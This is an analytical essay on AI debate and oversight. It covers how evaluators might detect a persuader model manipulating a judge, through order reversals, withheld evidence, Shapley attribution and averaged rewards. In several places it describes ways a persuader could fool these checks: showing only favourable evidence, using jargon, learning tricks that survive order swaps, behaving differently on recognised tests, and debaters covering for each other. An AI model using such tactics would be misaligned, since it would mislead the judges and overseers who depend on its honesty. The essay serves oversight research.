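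Even if manipulation made reversals more likely, a reversal might be weak evidence that a particular persuader is manipulative. Suppose one persuader in ten is manipulative, and the verdict reverses in 30% of manipulative cases and 20% of honest ones. In 1,000 cases, manipulative persuaders would account for 30 reversals and honest ones for 180. A reversal would raise the chance of manipulation from 10% to only 14%, and a stable verdict would lower it to 9%. These rates are invented, and Liu and colleagues' experiment can't provide real ones because the speaking order never changed within a story.

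Manipulation can also make reversals less likely. Suppose that, in log-odds, a judge prefers the persuader's answer by 0.5 and going first adds 1 for either side. The persuader's side leads by 1.5 when it goes first and trails by 0.5 when it goes second, so the verdict reverses. If the persuader adds impressive jargon that raises its side's log-odds by 1, it leads by 2.5 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so the verdict no longer reverses and the warning sign is gone.

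Reversals may depend more on the judge than on the persuader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight language-model judges and found that the more accurate ones changed far fewer verdicts when the answers were swapped (a correlation of −0.96). The reversal rate fell from 32% for the small Qwen3-1.7B to between 12% and 15% for MiniMax's models. A measure of bias towards answers padded with filler also fell, from 0.55 to about 0.13. An evaluator who switches to a more accurate judge will therefore see fewer reversals, even if the persuaders are equally manipulative.

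### Evidence left out

Suppose seven independent pieces of evidence bear on a claim. Three each double the odds that it is true, and four each halve them. A judge who starts from even odds and sees all seven pieces should reach odds of 8 × 1/16, or 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance that it is true.

A persuader shows the judge only the three favourable pieces. If the judge assumes they are all the evidence, each piece doubles the odds, taking them from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. All six possible orders give 8 to 1, so the average is also 8 to 1. No verdict reverses, every statement is true, and the judge has weighed each piece correctly.

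The judge's mistake is to ignore how the persuader chose the evidence. A judge who knew that there were seven pieces, and that the persuader would show every favourable one, could infer that the other four were unfavourable and reach 1 to 2 without seeing them. Some participants in Barnett and colleagues' stick game reasoned similarly when they took a weak stick as a sign that the others were worse. But this inference requires some idea of how much evidence exists and what the persuader knows, and a judge often has no idea of either.

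*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate with a judge who makes this mistake. Two debaters know every relevant fact and take turns revealing one at a time. They tell the truth because the judge could check a claim and punish a lie. The judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why a debater picked it.

When the facts are independent evidence, each one adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Both debaters do best by revealing their strongest points, and the judge's final belief is the same whoever speaks first. But the judge will still be wrong if the debaters run out of time before presenting evidence that would have changed the balance.

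| What the judge hears | Final odds for the claim |
|---|---|
| One persuader's three favourable pieces | 8 to 1 |
| A debate with three arguments per side | 1 to 1 |
| A debate with four arguments per side | 1 to 2 |
| All seven pieces | 1 to 2 |

When each side makes three arguments, the judge ends at even odds and the opponent has one unused piece of evidence. A fourth turn lets the opponent use it, while the claim's supporter has only irrelevant points left.

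A short debate does worse when one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose that 30 pieces of evidence, each lowering the odds by 10%, replace the four that halve them. All the evidence together gives odds of about 1 to 3 in favour. But a judge who hears only three arguments per side ends at almost 6 to 1 in favour, whoever speaks first.

### What a large order effect can reveal

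In other debates in Kovařík and Carey's model, the outcome depends on who opens, and the second debater has the advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring this advantage as a check on the debate. If reversing the speaking order makes a large difference, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth.

Suppose the judge ends with a belief of 80% in one order and 20% in the other. These beliefs are 60 points apart, so whatever the correct answer is, at least one of them is off by 30 points or more. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the gap between the beliefs.

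An order effect is a useful warning about the debate, but it doesn't mean either debater did anything wrong. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples works like a lamp with many switches, which is on when an odd number are up. The judge assumes nearly all the switches are down, but they are all up. Each time a debater reveals another raised switch, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer. If there are too many switches to mention in the time available, the last speaker can decide the verdict by revealing one more switch or by changing the subject. The order effect is then as large as it can be, though neither debater has said anything false.

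The check can also miss a serious failure. Suppose a machine is safe if and only if it passed four separate tests, and it passed them all. The judge initially thinks the machine had a 10% chance of passing each test. With three turns per side, the supporter can reveal three passes while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the probability that the machine is safe at 10%, whichever side speaks first, when the right answer is 100%.

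With one more turn, the supporter could reveal the fourth pass. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate in their model always reaches the truth if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because either debater can then reveal every fact without the other's help.

### How much each argument moved the judge

An evaluator could look beyond the final verdict and work out how much each argument contributed to it. The usual method is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could have joined.

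Suppose a persuader makes two arguments that someone robbed a shop:

- A: A red van drove away from the shop at nine.
- B: The suspect owns a red van and was out driving it at nine.

On its own, A doesn't affect the judge's belief in the suspect's guilt, and B raises it by 10 percentage points. Together they raise it by 40 points.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
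| B, then A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The judge ends with the same belief in both orders, but each argument seems to have more effect when it comes second, because it completes the connection. Averaging over the two orders divides the credit between the arguments without favouring either position.

The ordinary Shapley value assumes that the total doesn't depend on the order. Suppose the judge makes the connection only if the van at the shop comes up first, so the total is 40 points with A first and 10 with B first. The average total is then 25 points, and there is more than one way to divide it.

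*The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) generalizes the Shapley value by measuring what each player adds when it joins last. This gives A nothing and B all 25 points, because A never adds anything when it comes after B. Sánchez and Bergantiños later proposed trying the newcomer in every position and averaging the results, which gives A 7.5 points and B 17.5. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) illustrates the difference with a game in which only one order of the players earns anything. The first method gives all the credit to the last player in that order, and the second divides it equally among the players. When order matters, the measure of how much an argument moved the judge therefore depends on the method chosen.

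Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) use this kind of average in *OrdShap* to separate an item's contribution from the effect of its position. They studied models that make predictions from sequences, such as a patient's test results, and found that reordering the results could change whether a model predicted a long hospital stay. For each item, they calculate its average contribution over all positions and how its contribution changes as it moves later in the sequence. An evaluator could do the same with a judge to find out which of a persuader's arguments owe their effect to their position.

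None of these methods can show whether an argument should have moved the judge. By definition, the Shapley value gives the same share to two players who always add the same amount, so if the judge believes a forged receipt as readily as a real one, the two receipts get equal credit.

The method also doesn't account for what the persuader left out. In the example with seven pieces of evidence, the three favourable ones raise the judge's belief from 50% to 89%, and each gets a third of the increase, or 13 points. All three should count in the claim's favour. The problem is that the persuader omitted the other four, which get no value because they never entered the calculation.

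A developer could train a manipulative persuader to seek a high Shapley value. *SAVOIR* (2026) already uses Shapley values to reward individual utterances in a conversation, and interprets a high value as a sign of strategic usefulness.

### What a persuader learns from an averaged verdict

Suppose developers train a persuader by rewarding it for the judge's average verdict over both positions. Let *t* be how much everything in its presentation that bears on the right answer moves the judge toward its side, *m* how much everything else in the presentation does, and *b* the advantage of going first.

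As in the earlier formulas, *b* cancels in the average, which leaves *t* + *m*. A point of *m* is still worth as much as a point of *t*, so the persuader has the same reason as before to flatter the judge, sound certain and leave out inconvenient facts. It also has a reason to use jargon if jargon is easier to produce than evidence. Liu and colleagues measured their 8.6-point shift after averaging over position. Khan and colleagues' judges became less accurate as single persuaders became more persuasive.

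Averaging can also change which tricks a persuader learns. Imagine one trick that gains 20 points when the persuader goes first and nothing when it goes second, and another that gains 12 points in either position. A persuader that always goes first does better with the 20-point trick. With an averaged reward, that trick is worth only 10 points, so the persuader does better with the 12-point trick. Training on averages therefore favours tricks that work equally well in both positions, which swapping the order can't expose.

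*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a related problem when AI systems do safety research that people find hard to check. It argues that their mistakes will be harder to spot than those of human researchers, partly because the systems are under optimisation pressure.

### Errors that don't average out

Geoffrey Irving's distinction between random and systematic errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explains why averaging has limits. Asking a judge the same question often enough will reveal the right answer if the judge's errors are random, but not if the judge is systematically wrong about that question. In that case, a safe procedure has to rely on different questions.

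An order effect becomes a random error once the evaluator draws the order by chance, which is why averaging removes it. Many other errors are the same in every order. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five weaknesses in human supervision of AI:

- biased judgment that depends on context
- disagreement about values
- limited attention and time
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
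- too little expertise to check the work

Order effects are only one part of the first weakness. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, points out that an irrelevant extra option can also change people's preferences. A persuader could exploit this by adding a third answer that resembles its own but is clearly worse. This answer would appear in all six orders, so averaging over them would leave much of its effect in place.

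Adding judges doesn't necessarily help either. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that language-model judges tended to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons as one another, and that a majority of five was no better than the best single judge. It also cites an analysis in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. One person's preference doesn't prove which answer is better, but a persuader that has learned how to win one of these models' votes may well win them all.

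Irving suggests designing debates on the assumption that the judge is wrong about a small share of questions, and that the designers don't know which ones. One debater tries to establish a claim, and the opponent may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. The claim succeeds only if the argument for it can withstand that many errors, wherever they are. An opponent can defeat a case that depends on a single answer by overwriting that answer. If the case depends on a majority of 1,000 answers and the opponent can overwrite 1% of them, about ten will change and the case will usually survive.

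It is hard to decide which questions to count. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer them towards strange questions that fall mostly within the other 1%. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. In reply, Irving suggested comparing the judges with larger teams that have more time and expertise, or raising the assumed error rate until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little.

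### Evidence that could reveal manipulation

The most direct check is to ask questions whose answers the evaluator knows but the judge doesn't, and see whether the persuader leads the judge away from the truth. But a persuader can be honestly mistaken, and one that uses tricks to defend a correct answer will pass. The persuader may also behave differently on questions it recognises as tests.

Having the same persuader argue for both sides reveals more. Suppose the judge believes persuader X 80% of the time when it defends the right answer and 70% of the time when it defends the wrong one. For persuader Y, the figures are 80% and 20%. Averaged over the two cases, the judge reaches the right answer 55% of the time with X and 80% of the time with Y. X usually wins whichever answer it defends, but that doesn't prove that it uses tricks. There may be real evidence on both sides, and a judge who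 hears only one side can't weigh it against the other.

An opponent can supply what a persuader leaves out, as in the example with seven pieces of evidence, but only if the opponent knows the missing facts, has time to present them and wants to. Kovařík and Carey warn that two debaters may cover for each other if the rules allow both to be rewarded. The judge also has to understand the reply. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes earlier experiments with human debaters in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. One proposed remedy for ambiguity is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy can't adjust its answers to suit what the opponent said later.

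Kovařík and Carey also suggest holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, though they note that this question could be harder to judge than the original one. The second debate would also need a standard of fairness, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. This describes subliminal advertising well, and also jargon that impresses people who don't understand it. It describes selective evidence less well, because the judge who reached 8 to 1 was reasoning carefully about true statements. A defender could reply that withholding evidence subverts reasoning even if it doesn't bypass it.

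Another account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to make what the manipulator regards as a mistake, such as holding a false belief, feeling an unsuitable emotion or paying attention to the wrong thing. By this standard, a persuader that hides four pieces of evidence it knows to be good is manipulative, but one that hides them while believing they are worthless isn't. A common objection is that some manipulation doesn't seem to involve a mistake. For example, someone who gives in to constant nagging may understand the situation perfectly.

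On a third view, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, and the central cases are nagging and emotional blackmail. This view hardly covers selective evidence, so some philosophers count both trickery and pressure as manipulation.

Others define a manipulator as someone who chooses whatever influences people, without caring whether it helps them see good reasons. This definition seems to suit a persuader trained only to win verdicts, since nobody has to show that the persuader intends to deceive. But it may be too broad, since it would include a lawyer who presents only sound arguments but does so purely because they win cases.

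All of these accounts depend on how the influence works, or on what the persuader believes, intends or cares about. Two persuaders could present the same three pieces of evidence and get the same verdicts in all six orders, even if only one of them knew about the other four pieces. An evaluator couldn't distinguish the two persuaders from the verdicts, but might be able to from a record of what each had read.

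An evaluator can avoid questions about intentions by defining manipulation as moving a verdict through features that don't bear on the right answer. The evaluator can then change one feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdict moves. Whether it should move depends on the feature. One test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) put a flaw into an answer, so a judge whose verdict stayed the same had made a mistake. If the change adds only jargon, the verdict should stay the same. It is harder to tell whether some other features bear on the answer, such as the extra supporting detail in Liu and colleagues' verbose speeches, and the evaluator has to decide this before using the result as evidence for or against the persuader.
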